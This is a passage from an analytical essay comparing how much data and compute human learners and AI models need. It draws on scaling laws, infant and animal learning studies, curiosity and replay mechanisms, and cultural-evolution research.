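The ARC-AGI puzzles test this kind of learning. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved 76% of a hidden set of these puzzles, and 88% when it used 172 times as much compute. The LessWrong essay argues that results from the past two years suggest that models with richer knowledge need fewer examples to learn a new pattern, and are getting closer to people in this respect.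 A commenter objected that even these puzzles are easier for solvers that see the way people do, so they don't measure learning on its own.

In-context learning narrows the gap only for a model that has already trained on a huge amount of text. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models by giving them examples in the input, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from them. They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that the circuits needed for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 20 to 40 times what a 12-year-old has heard, and children pick up new words quickly long before that age. Richer data or a different model design might make the circuits form sooner, which Charpentier and colleagues suggest as a goal for future research.

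### Could size explain the gap?

Larger networks need less data. The LessWrong essay puts the brain at 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos, one of the largest models. Evolution could add connections but couldn't lengthen childhood indefinitely, so it may have produced a huge network that learns from little data.

The Chinchilla scaling law, which Patel used to argue against this explanation, makes it possible to check. Hoffmann and colleagues published the law in 2022, and Besiroglu and colleagues corrected its numbers in 2024:

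L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

L is the prediction error, and an error of L is roughly equivalent to guessing among e^L equally likely tokens. For a model with unlimited parameters (N) trained on a child's 130 million tokens (D), the middle term is zero and the last is 2.24, so the predicted error is 4.06, equivalent to guessing among 58 tokens. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, has a predicted error of 1.97, equivalent to guessing among 7. The unlimited model's predicted error is about the same as that of a model with only 40 million parameters trained on 800 million tokens.

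A network of unlimited size would need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla. Size would reduce the data needed by a factor of seven, in line with Patel's estimate of about ten, but the network would still need 1,400 times what a child hears. The saving is larger relative to a small network trained on a very large amount of data. To match a network with 32 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, an unlimited one would need about 320 billion tokens, which is 125 times fewer but still about 2,500 times what a child hears.

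This calculation goes far beyond the evidence for the law. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on 5 to 500 billion tokens, the smallest of which is nearly 40 times a child's 130 million, and no one has trained a network of unlimited size. The law also assumes that the model sees each token once and learns the way current models do. Above all, it describes how well a model predicts text, which people do worse than even the language models of 2022. A brain-sized network could predict text badly and still understand it as well as a child does. The law therefore makes it unlikely that size alone could produce a modern LLM from a child's data, but it is much weaker evidence about whether size could produce a child's abilities.

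With very little text, extra parameters may hardly help. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) presents a 12-million-parameter model that passes its input through the same layers several times. After training on 10 million words, the model averaged 48.48 on BabyLM's language tasks, compared with 48.99 for a GPT-2 model ten times its size. Repeated computation can partly make up for having fewer parameters, though the two models also differ in other ways.

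Network size may matter more for cars. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has more than 4,000 times as many synapses. Tesla and Waymo already train their software in simulated worlds that large models generate, so the lack of a world model can't explain why they need so many miles. The essay therefore attributes the need to the small size of the network that fits in the car, and suggests that fully solving self-driving may take better hardware. However, nobody has established that driving follows the same law as text.

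### Does saving data cost more compute?

Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to need little data and little compute. The LessWrong essayist thinks known methods can close most of the data gap, but predicts that saving data will increasingly conflict with saving compute, because most of these methods do more computation for each piece of real experience. World models do this by simulating experience, searching, and replaying old experience. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text, but each pass takes as much compute as it would on new text.

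Another example is a method that Yang and colleagues published in 2025. It finds related documents in a collection, trains a model to write one from the other, and adds the documents this model writes to the training data. On question-answering tests, models of up to six billion parameters gained up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have given them. Finding the related documents and writing the new ones took extra compute.

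Some methods save both data and compute. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 160 million tokens of grid patterns that followed simple made-up rules. When they then trained it on ordinary text, it learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without this preparation. Preparing a model with the patterns also worked better than preparing it with ten times as many tokens of web text. In simulated movement tasks, EfficientZero V2 scored about as well as another program, TD-MPC2, from the same amount of experience (723 against 741). On one of these tasks, it used nearly 800 times less compute per decision. It took almost as long to train as TD-MPC2, however, so most of the saving would come when running the trained program.

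*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between training compute and scores. In 2025, after the organisers had limited how much models could repeat the training text, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship in the text-only tracks. Extra compute probably helped in 2024 partly because it let models go over the same text many more times.

The essay's author concludes that training AGI will probably take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer GPU can supply, though a trained system might run on one. This conclusion is based on known methods, and an undiscovered method could need less compute. Byrnes replied in the comments that his forecast of low compute requirements depends less on sample efficiency than on his estimate of the brain's computation, which the essay hardly discusses.

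Byrnes also defends the driving comparison. He says that if an AI spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then had 30 hours of lessons in a real car, no known general learning algorithm would let it drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author doubts that it would be easier, and thinks the resulting network would be too big for a car. He gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with a few known improvements, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. But he agrees that some ideas are still missing.

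The cost of compute alone doesn't answer Byrnes's argument. Even at the high estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 18 years, roughly a ninth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. If learning from the same experience would take known algorithms more compute than companies can afford, those algorithms use compute less efficiently than the brain does. A stronger answer is that nobody has run the experiment, which would take 18 years' worth of varied experience in a form that a machine could learn from, and possibly a network with over 100 trillion parameters.

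Byrnes also thinks that imagined practice should count as experience. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important. By that standard, EfficientZero V2 learns its Atari games from thousands of hours of practice. He argues that people can't get that much extra practice by imagining it, because imagined practice takes the place of real experience. Someone playing chess in their head pays little attention to the world around them. One commenter suggested that the brain might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

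He accepts that imagined practice is valuable to engineers with plenty of compute and little data, such as roboticists. But every imagined step takes computation, so a program that needs two hours of real play and 7,000 hours of imagined play matches a person's sample efficiency but may not be as compute-efficient as a gaming-GPU forecast requires.

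## What do a body, curiosity and replay add to human learning?

Two learners with the same algorithm can learn very different amounts from an hour of experience if one chooses what to look at and goes over it again at night, while the other takes in whatever comes along, once. If people learn from little data mainly because they gather and reuse experience well, part of the brain's advantage lies outside its learning rule, and developers could copy that part without discovering a new algorithm.

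### Learning by moving

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens have to move in order to learn to use their eyes. They raised kittens in the dark, then placed them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked while the other sat in a small gondola, which bars and chains moved along a matching path. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten changed the view by its own steps. After about 30 hours, the walking kittens stretched out a paw when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The passive kittens did neither reliably, but they caught up after two days of moving freely in the light. These tests measured how well sight guides movement, so they don't show that the passive kittens failed to learn what things look like.

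Infants practise walking so much that it is a poor example of learning from little data. Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed more than 130 infants aged 12 to 19 months in a playroom, and another 15 at home. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), they reported an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* gives daily totals of 14,208 steps and 102 falls, equivalent to six hours at those rates. Over seven months, that comes to about three million steps and more than 20,000 falls. In 2022 a four-legged robot running an early version of Dreamer learned to stand up and walk in about an hour, though balancing on two legs is harder.

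This practice also transfers less than one might expect. Adolph found in 1997 that infants who are experienced crawlers avoid slopes too steep for them. When the same infants start to walk, they step over the edge of such slopes and have to learn the danger again.

Varied practice seems to help. For *Variety Wins*, researchers recorded the winding, stop-and-start paths of 90 infants at play and used them to train a team of simulated soccer robots. This team beat teams trained on straight lines, circles and squares. All the teams used the same learning method, so better data can produce some of the gains that people attribute to a better algorithm.

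### What one child saw and heard

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on recordings from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video they used runs for 61 hours, about 1% of the child's waking time. It contains 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances, with no labels showing which object a word refers to. One part of the network turns a frame into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for an utterance. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance had occurred together, and less alike if they hadn't.

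The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames, and it had to pick the frame that matched. It was right 61.6% of the time over 22 everyday words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a similar model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7%, about five percentage points higher, with more than 10,000 times as many training examples. When Vong and colleagues paired the child's frames and utterances at random for training, accuracy fell to 26.7%, so the network had learned from what was said and seen at the same moment.

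The network did much worse with unfamiliar pictures. On photographs of single objects against a white background, it scored 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%. The network had learned to recognize many of the child's own things from the recordings, but had learned little about how other balls or buckets might look.

*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children. Networks learned words from each child's recordings, and differences between the children's data seemed to matter more than differences in network design.

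Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their network benefits from the child's behaviour. The child had already turned towards interesting objects, picked them up and drawn adults into talking about them. In 2018 Bambach, Crandall, Smith and Yu measured this kind of benefit by training image-recognition networks on what toddlers and their parents saw while playing with the same toys. Networks learned to recognise the toys better when trained on the toddlers' views, in which the toys looked larger and appeared from more angles, than when trained on the parents' views.

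### How much data do the senses supply?

Counting words leaves out nearly everything that reaches a child's senses. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put total sensory input at around 10⁹ bits per second. Each eye has about six million colour-sensitive cells, and each can transmit about 270 bits per second. The retina compresses this signal before sending it along a million nerve fibres. Each fibre carries at most about 50 spikes per second and 2 bits per spike, so together they transmit at most 10⁸ bits per second. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig retinas under more natural conditions and estimated about 10⁷ bits per second for a human eye.

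Behaviour uses far less information. A good typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. Someone who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, a record at the time, took in 18 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that such figures count only what changes the outcome of a task. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it isn't counted.

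A child has been awake for about 2 × 10⁸ seconds by age 12. The table compares the child's data with 40 trillion tokens of training text, which hold about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits at four bits per token.

| What counts as data | Bits per second | Bits by age 12 | Compared with the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals from the eye's light-sensitive cells | 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1,250 times as much |
| Optic nerve, upper limit | 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 125 times as much |
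| Optic nerve, natural conditions | 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | About 12 times as much |
| Information that affects behaviour | 10 | 2 × 10⁹ | One 80,000th |

A child gets far more data than an LLM or far less, depending on what you count as data. The figures for visual data overstate how much there is to learn, because one moment usually looks much like the next.

Zheng and Meister think the figure of 10 bits per second applies to learning as well. Even someone who took in information at a card champion's rate, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than four gigabytes. They answer the objection that people also learn unconsciously with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world where lines covered a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, a change of log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But learning something can take far more bits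 of data than the lesson itself contains. Whether a coin lands heads 50% or 51% of the time is a single bit, and it takes more than 20,000 tosses to be 95% sure. The rate of 10 bits per second is therefore little help in estimating how much visual experience a brain needs.

Byrnes, like Patel, points to the normal intelligence of people who are blind, or both deaf and blind, as evidence against the importance of rich sensory data. He estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory input, and that vision and hearing together supply more than 99.5%.

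The evidence on blindness is strong. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024) found that the vocabularies of 40 blind toddlers lagged behind those of sighted children by about half a year on average. That is a small delay for learners who lack nearly all the usual visual input, and blind adults succeed in most professions. For people born both deaf and blind, the evidence comes mostly from a few individuals. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind person, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Marie Heurtin, born deaf and blind in France in 1885, began lessons at ten and learned to read Braille. Many other people born deaf and blind have conditions that also affect the brain, which makes fair comparisons difficult.

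If vision carries 10⁷ bits per second, Byrnes's percentages imply that a person without sight or hearing receives at most about 10¹³ bits by age 12. That is a sixteenth of what the LLM gets from its text, so an abundance of raw data can't be what makes people intelligent. This 16-fold gap is still much smaller than the 300,000-fold gap in words. The success of blind and deafblind people is evidence against the importance of data volume, but it doesn't show that acting is unimportant, because they can still reach for things and feel what happens, unlike Held and Hein's passive kittens.

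### Curiosity

In games where points are rare, developers can add a reward for reaching new situations. Never Give Up, which DeepMind published in 2020, computes its reward roughly as follows:

reward = points + β × (novelty in this attempt) × (novelty over all of training)

The constant β sets how much novelty counts. The program measures novelty within the current attempt by comparing the situation with those it has already met in that attempt. If it has met about n similar ones, the novelty is about 1/√n, so the hundredth visit to a room counts a tenth as much as the first. The program measures novelty over all of training with two networks. One has fixed random settings and turns each screen into numbers, and the other learns to predict those numbers. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the screens become familiar. The program turns this error into a multiplier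 between 1 and 5.

A program rewarded for surprise can get stuck in front of a television showing random noise, since every picture is new. Never Give Up avoids this by comparing screens using a network trained to infer which action led from one screen to the next. Representing things the player can't affect, such as the noise, does little to help the network infer the action.

Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points in the game Pitfall!, where no earlier program had scored without human examples or hand-made features. Its successor, Agent57, also learned how much to explore and how far ahead to plan. It was the first program to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of a common Atari test. Agent57 scored about 80,000 points in Private Eye, compared with about 100 for EfficientZero V2.

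But Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass the human score in every game, which is 42 years of play at 60 frames per second. The human testers had practised each game for about two hours. DeepMind later cut this 200-fold, to about 75 days of play for the program. So a novelty reward lets a program find rare points, but finding them still takes far longer than it takes a person.

Infants are more selective than these programs about what they watch and explore. In 2012 Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin showed sequences of events to seven- and eight-month-olds, who looked away soonest when the next event was very predictable or very surprising. Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or float. The infants preferred to explore that toy and learned a new fact about it better than about a toy that had behaved normally. Infants who had seen the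 toy pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it float tended to drop it.

Neither experiment measured how much data such choices save, but in theory the saving can be large. To find a boundary somewhere among 1,000 positions, a learner who chooses where to look needs about ten tries, because each one can halve the remaining range, while a learner who gets random examples needs about a thousand. Most real problems can't be halved this way with each try, and a learner must already know a good deal to pick informative questions. LLMs get some of this benefit from reinforcement learning, which gives them feedback on their own mistakes instead of on text that people wrote.

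### Replay

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, helps store memories of events. When a rat runs through a maze, certain hippocampal neurons fire at certain places. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that neurons which had fired together during a run tended to fire together again while the rat slept. Later recordings showed the neurons replaying whole routes in order, in bursts of about a tenth of a second and up to 20 times faster than the rat had run them. Some replays start at a reward and go backwards. Others join parts of a maze into a path the rat has never taken.

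Girardeau and colleagues (2009) showed that the bursts matter for learning by interrupting them with brief electrical pulses while rats slept. These rats were slower to learn where food was than rats that received the pulses at other moments.

In people, researchers usually have to infer replay from magnetic fields outside the head. Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) taught volunteers a rule for ordering pictures, then showed them new pictures in a scrambled order. While the volunteers rested, their brain activity ran through the new pictures in the order the rule required, at about 50 milliseconds per step. Buch and colleagues (2021) had people practise typing a short sequence, with ten-second breaks. During the breaks, their brains replayed the sequence about 20 times faster than they had typed it, and people with more replay improved more.

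AI programs use a simpler form of replay. DQN, the DeepMind program that made Atari games a standard test in 2015, stored its latest million moments and trained on random selections from them, using each moment about eight times. This store, called a replay buffer, holds exact records. The hippocampus appears to favour some events over others, replay them in sequence and recombine them, so its replay is closer to imagined practice in a world model.

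Byrnes argues that imagined practice can't add much for people because it takes the place of real experience. This objection applies less to replay, which is fast and needs no attention, and a sleeping person has little other input to miss. But the amount of replay looks modest. If bursts came once a second through eight hours of sleep, and each covered two seconds of experience, they would add up to 16 hours, enough to go over a waking day once. By comparison, EfficientZero V2 revisits each moment about 256 times and simulates thousands of further steps. If replay explains much of human sample efficiency, the brain must choose very well what to replay or learn a lot from each repetition.

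Some people also learn well with a badly damaged hippocampus. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997) described three people with such damage from birth or childhood. They could hardly remember the events of a day, yet they attended ordinary schools, and their language, reading and factual knowledge were average or slightly below. Part of the hippocampus had survived in each of them, so replay may have continued. Still, their schooling suggests that people can learn much of what they know without normal memory for events.

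### Seeing and acting in late 2026

If learning to see requires a body, models without one should do badly at perception. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures on another visual test to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning.

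The cause of such errors is hard to determine. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a picture of someone who faces the viewer but looks to the left, which several leading models mistook for eye contact. According to its analysis, a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model misperceived the picture. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their percentages don't measure performance in ordinary use.

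On some visual tasks, a lifetime in a body gives people no advantage over AI models. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgements about where objects are after something has moved. GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of the questions about relative position correctly, compared with 87.2% for people, and its lead was larger on questions about exact distances. People often answered as if nothing had moved. The comparison is approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

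AI has quickly become better at controlling robots. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, though they could complete real tasks by supervising a controller that engineers had already trained. By November, general language models ranked first and second in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

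Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of learning from little practice. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid on ten kinds of task. For each kind, it had five practice attempts, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and never failed at playing a toy piano or adding on an abacus. Across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry stayed in the washing machine.

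The pattern is roughly what we would expect if a body mattered for some skills and not others. A model can work out in words or code which piano key comes next, but handling cloth takes constant small corrections, which infants practise for thousands of hours. The robot's three-fingered hands may also explain some of the failures. A fairer test of the body's contribution would let the model's network change with practice and give it as many attempts as a toddler makes.

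## How much of human ability comes from upbringing and culture?

Another objection to the efficiency argument is that a twenty-watt brain produces science or companies only after about two decades of care and teaching. It also relies on knowledge that people built up over thousands of generations, such as how to count, write and treat infections. If most human ability comes from this inheritance, then counting only a brain's lifetime compute leaves out the largest share of the compute behind that ability, and the brain's learning algorithm may be less remarkable than it looks.

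The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has developed the best-known account of how this inheritance works. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations, not from the raw processing power of individual brains. They call such a network of people a collective brain. It produces more inventions when it has more members, when they know different things, and when they are well connected. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain*, they attribute innovation mainly to luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. Individuals become cleverer by inheriting the results. A schoolchild who knows fractions and decimals can solve problems that the smartest people in societies without them could not.

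People can benefit from a tradition without understanding it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (2020) repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe. Doses too small to taste still do serious harm over years, so a cook who relied on her own judgement might well skip some steps.

### Toddlers and apes

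Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It holds that people evolved special skills for communicating with and learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities. If so, young children should do much better than apes at social tasks but no better at tasks about the physical world. If people instead have more general intelligence than apes, children should do better at both.

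The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and judging which of two amounts was larger. Social tasks included following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
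| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Human brains are about three times the size of ape brains, yet the children did no better overall than the chimpanzees on tasks involving objects. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children matched them with a quarter of the experience. The children also did better on three of the four tests of cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the special human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

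Later studies cast doubt on the test. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), ravens did too. If the test barely distinguishes ravens from chimpanzees, equal scores for children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks are weak evidence that their abilities are equal.

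Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that such studies compare Western children with captive apes that grew up without Western styles of social interaction. On this view, some of the children's lead in social tasks comes from two and a half years of upbringing. That would strengthen the case that upbringing matters while weakening the case for specially evolved social skills.

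### Stranded explorers and lost tools

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that individual intelligence is not enough to work out how to live in an unfamiliar place, and cites explorers who failed. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. Every member of the expedition died. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage sled dogs, and his crew survived.

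The expedition had other problems besides ignorance. *Cannibalism*, a 2023 review of medical and legal issues, lists lead poisoning, botulism and scurvy among the proposed explanations for its fate. Franklin also had 129 men to feed in a place where the Inuit hunted in small groups, whereas Amundsen had a crew of six. And the sailors had guns and plenty of metal, so they didn't have to reinvent Inuit harpoons. The case therefore shows that local knowledge was very valuable, but not how long a small, healthy group would have needed to work it out.

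Lost technologies are better evidence. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They remembered these things but couldn't make them, and their numbers fell. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and reintroduced the tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

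Henrich (2004) modelled how a small population can lose skills even without an epidemic. Suppose that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread of β, and a lucky or gifted learner may surpass the teacher. With N learners, the skill of the best person changes in each generation by an average of

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

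A larger population is more likely to produce someone who surpasses the teacher. If α (how far the typical learner falls short of the teacher) is seven times β (how widely learners' results vary), a group needs about 600 learners to keep its skills from declining. If α is nine times β, it needs about 4,500.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, where people's tools became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. Critics doubt that population size was the cause. Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on how risky their environment is, and Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) found little support in the archaeological record for a general link between population size and toolkits. Tasmanians may also have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. That explanation doesn't fit the Polar Inuit, who wanted the lost tools as soon as they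 saw them again.

### What schooling adds

Schools pass on culture deliberately, so researchers can measure some of their effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. They used three kinds of study to separate the effect of school from the tendency of brighter pupils to stay longer:

- Among people with similar scores in childhood, each extra year of education went with 1.2 more IQ points later in life.
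- When governments raised the school-leaving age, each extra year added 2.1 points.
- When children fell just either side of the birthday cutoff for starting school, an extra year added 5.2 points.

One of the reforms took place in Norway, which extended compulsory schooling from seven to nine years in different areas at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015) reports a gain of 3.7 points per year among more than 100,000 men there. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Two years of school affected their scores more than inequalities in family background, or in genes linked to cognitive ability, had since birth. The evidence for university is weaker. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) finds a smaller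 benefit after allowing for errors in the earlier tests.

If every year of school added the overall average of 3.4 IQ points, 12 years would add 41 points, nearly the difference between an average person and someone in the top 0.3%. But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous study that tests whether the gains add up over the years, and they suspect that later years add less. They also couldn't tell whether school improves general ability or only particular skills. In the birthday studies, the gains were larger on tests of material that schools teach directly. All these studies compare children who grew up with language, books and numbers, so they can't show what a person would be like without them.

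### What people invent without a teacher

Byrnes bases his existence proof on people having created their own culture, including farming, science and computers, with no outside teacher and little genetic change since the split from chimpanzees. He compares present AI to a species that could do only parts of a project and needed angels to manage the rest.

His best example of invention without a teacher is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Until the late 1970s, most deaf children in Nicaragua grew up apart from one another and used improvised gestures with their hearing families. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of them together. The teachers focused on spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success, but the children developed shared signs in the playground and on the bus. Younger children who joined in the 1980s turned these into a fuller language. Ann Senghas and colleagues (2004)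 asked signers to describe a cartoon character rolling down a hill. The oldest group usually showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, as hearing people do when they gesture. Those who arrived later usually made two signs in sequence, much as spoken languages use separate words.

In about a decade, the children built a grammar that no adult had shown them, so their brains must do more than imitate. But they needed one another, since deaf children who grow up without other signers invent gestures with some structure but not a full language. Byrnes doubts that an LLM would produce grammatical language if its training data contained none. A fairer comparison would give a group of learners something to talk about. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel did this in 2017 with small simulated agents. The agents began to use and combine symbols for objects and actions, though their system was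 far simpler than a human language.

Inventing everything else took much longer. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, human brains stopped getting larger at least 200,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Even farming developed from older practices, as hunter-gatherers had long burned land to attract game and encouraged the plants they ate. Human brains were enough to create modern culture, as Byrnes rightly says, but it took a great many of them and a very long time.

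### Achievement and speed of learning

Culture can explain why people achieve so much without explaining why an individual learns so quickly. Present-day children and LLMs learn from the same culture, since LLMs train on what people have written. Yet a child learns to talk and reason from a tiny fraction of the words an LLM trains on, and the culture they share can't by itself explain that difference.

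Teaching might account for part of human ability. Adults answer a child's questions, correct mistakes and choose examples that suit what the child already knows. Apes get much less of this help. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) finds little evidence that adult apes teach, and reports that they mostly just let the young watch. Most of an LLM's training text also wasn't written to suit what the model has already learned.

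A learner also needs some ability of its own to benefit from others. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) describes a simulation in which social learning took hold only among agents of intermediate ability. Weaker agents gave each other unreliable information, and stronger ones had little need to learn from others. This suggests that culture builds on individual learning and can't replace it.

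The two can be hard to separate, however. Clarke and Heyes (2016) broadly agreed with Henrich's view in a review of his book, and Cecilia Heyes has since argued that children learn from the people around them even how to imitate and how to infer what others are thinking. If she is right, children learn part of what looks like the brain's learning algorithm. Engineers who copied only the brain's wiring rules would then get a system that learns more slowly than they expected.

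### Counting other people's brains

Including the compute of teachers' and parents' brains would add only about 5% to the total for a 30-year upbringing. Thirteen years of school at 1,000 hours a year, shared among 25 pupils, comes to 520 hours of a teacher's time per pupil. Two hours a day of a parent's full attention for 18 years comes to about 13,000 hours. Together these make about 50 million seconds, compared with about a billion seconds in 30 years. Even an adult who spent all 30 years teaching and caring for the child would only double the total.

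Earlier generations make far more difference. More than 100 billion people have ever lived. If they lived for 30 years on average, which is generous, their brains ran for about 10²⁰ seconds in total. At the low estimate of 10¹³ FLOP/s, that is 10³³ FLOP, or two million times the compute xAI used to train Grok 4. At the middle estimate, it is 200 million times Grok 4's training compute. Measured this way, humanity looks far less efficient than present AI.

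This is an upper limit, because people spent most of that time on daily life and on learning what others already knew. But even if only one second in a million added something lasting to human knowledge, the total at the low estimate would still be 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take a gaming GPU about 400,000 years. So if an AI had to rediscover human knowledge from scratch, a single GPU would be far too slow.

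A brain-like AI wouldn't have to repeat the work of past generations, because it could read the written record, as Byrnes expects his hypothetical systems to do when they need to learn about a new subject. A comparison between a brain-like learner and an LLM can therefore leave that work out. But the work is a reason to doubt that one isolated system would quickly go far beyond human knowledge just because a brain is efficient. No single brain has done that, and the collective-brain account suggests that it takes many minds.

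Some knowledge isn't written down. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite research which found that countries struggle to develop a new industry unless they already have related ones. The researchers attribute this to tacit knowledge, skills that people learn through apprenticeship and practice but can't put in a manual. An AI would have to learn such skills by working with equipment and people, and neither would speed up to match its chips. To an AI that grew up in the two weeks Byrnes expects, one minute of a teacher's speech would seem to last 13 hours.

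Existing LLMs could do much of the teaching instead. A million responses at about 10¹⁴ FLOP each would take 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1% of a lifetime's compute even by the low estimate of the brain's compute. No one knows whether these lessons would work as well as a parent's.

### Copying instead of raising

A society that wants a million engineers has to raise and educate a million people, while an AI developer could train one system and copy it. The time needed for training would then hardly limit how many systems could work. Each copy would have all the original's knowledge, including tacit skills, which no human expert can pass on so completely. Backups would also keep the systems from losing a skill the way the Polar Inuit lost the kayak.

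Although identical copies would be numerous and could share everything, they would make a poor collective brain in one respect, because they would start with the same knowledge and blind spots. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe experiments in which groups whose members had only partial contact found better solutions than fully connected groups, because the members didn't all settle early on the same approach. Copies would diverge as they worked in different jobs, though perhaps not in their basic ways of thinking.

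A developer who wanted more variety could give 1,000 systems separate upbringings and then copy each of them. At the low estimate of the brain's compute, that would take 10²⁵ FLOP, half of GPT-4's training compute. At the middle estimate, it would take twice the compute used to train Grok 4, and at the high estimate, 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

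## Did evolution supply a simple learning method or ready-made knowledge?

A child inherits the discoveries of earlier people through culture and the results of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection through its genes. If the genes carry a short learning algorithm and little else, engineers might find that algorithm and run it on modest hardware, as Byrnes expects. If the genes carry a lot of finely tuned knowledge, a person's upbringing is only the last stage of a very long training process, and a machine that copied only that stage would start at a disadvantage.

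### How much the genome can hold

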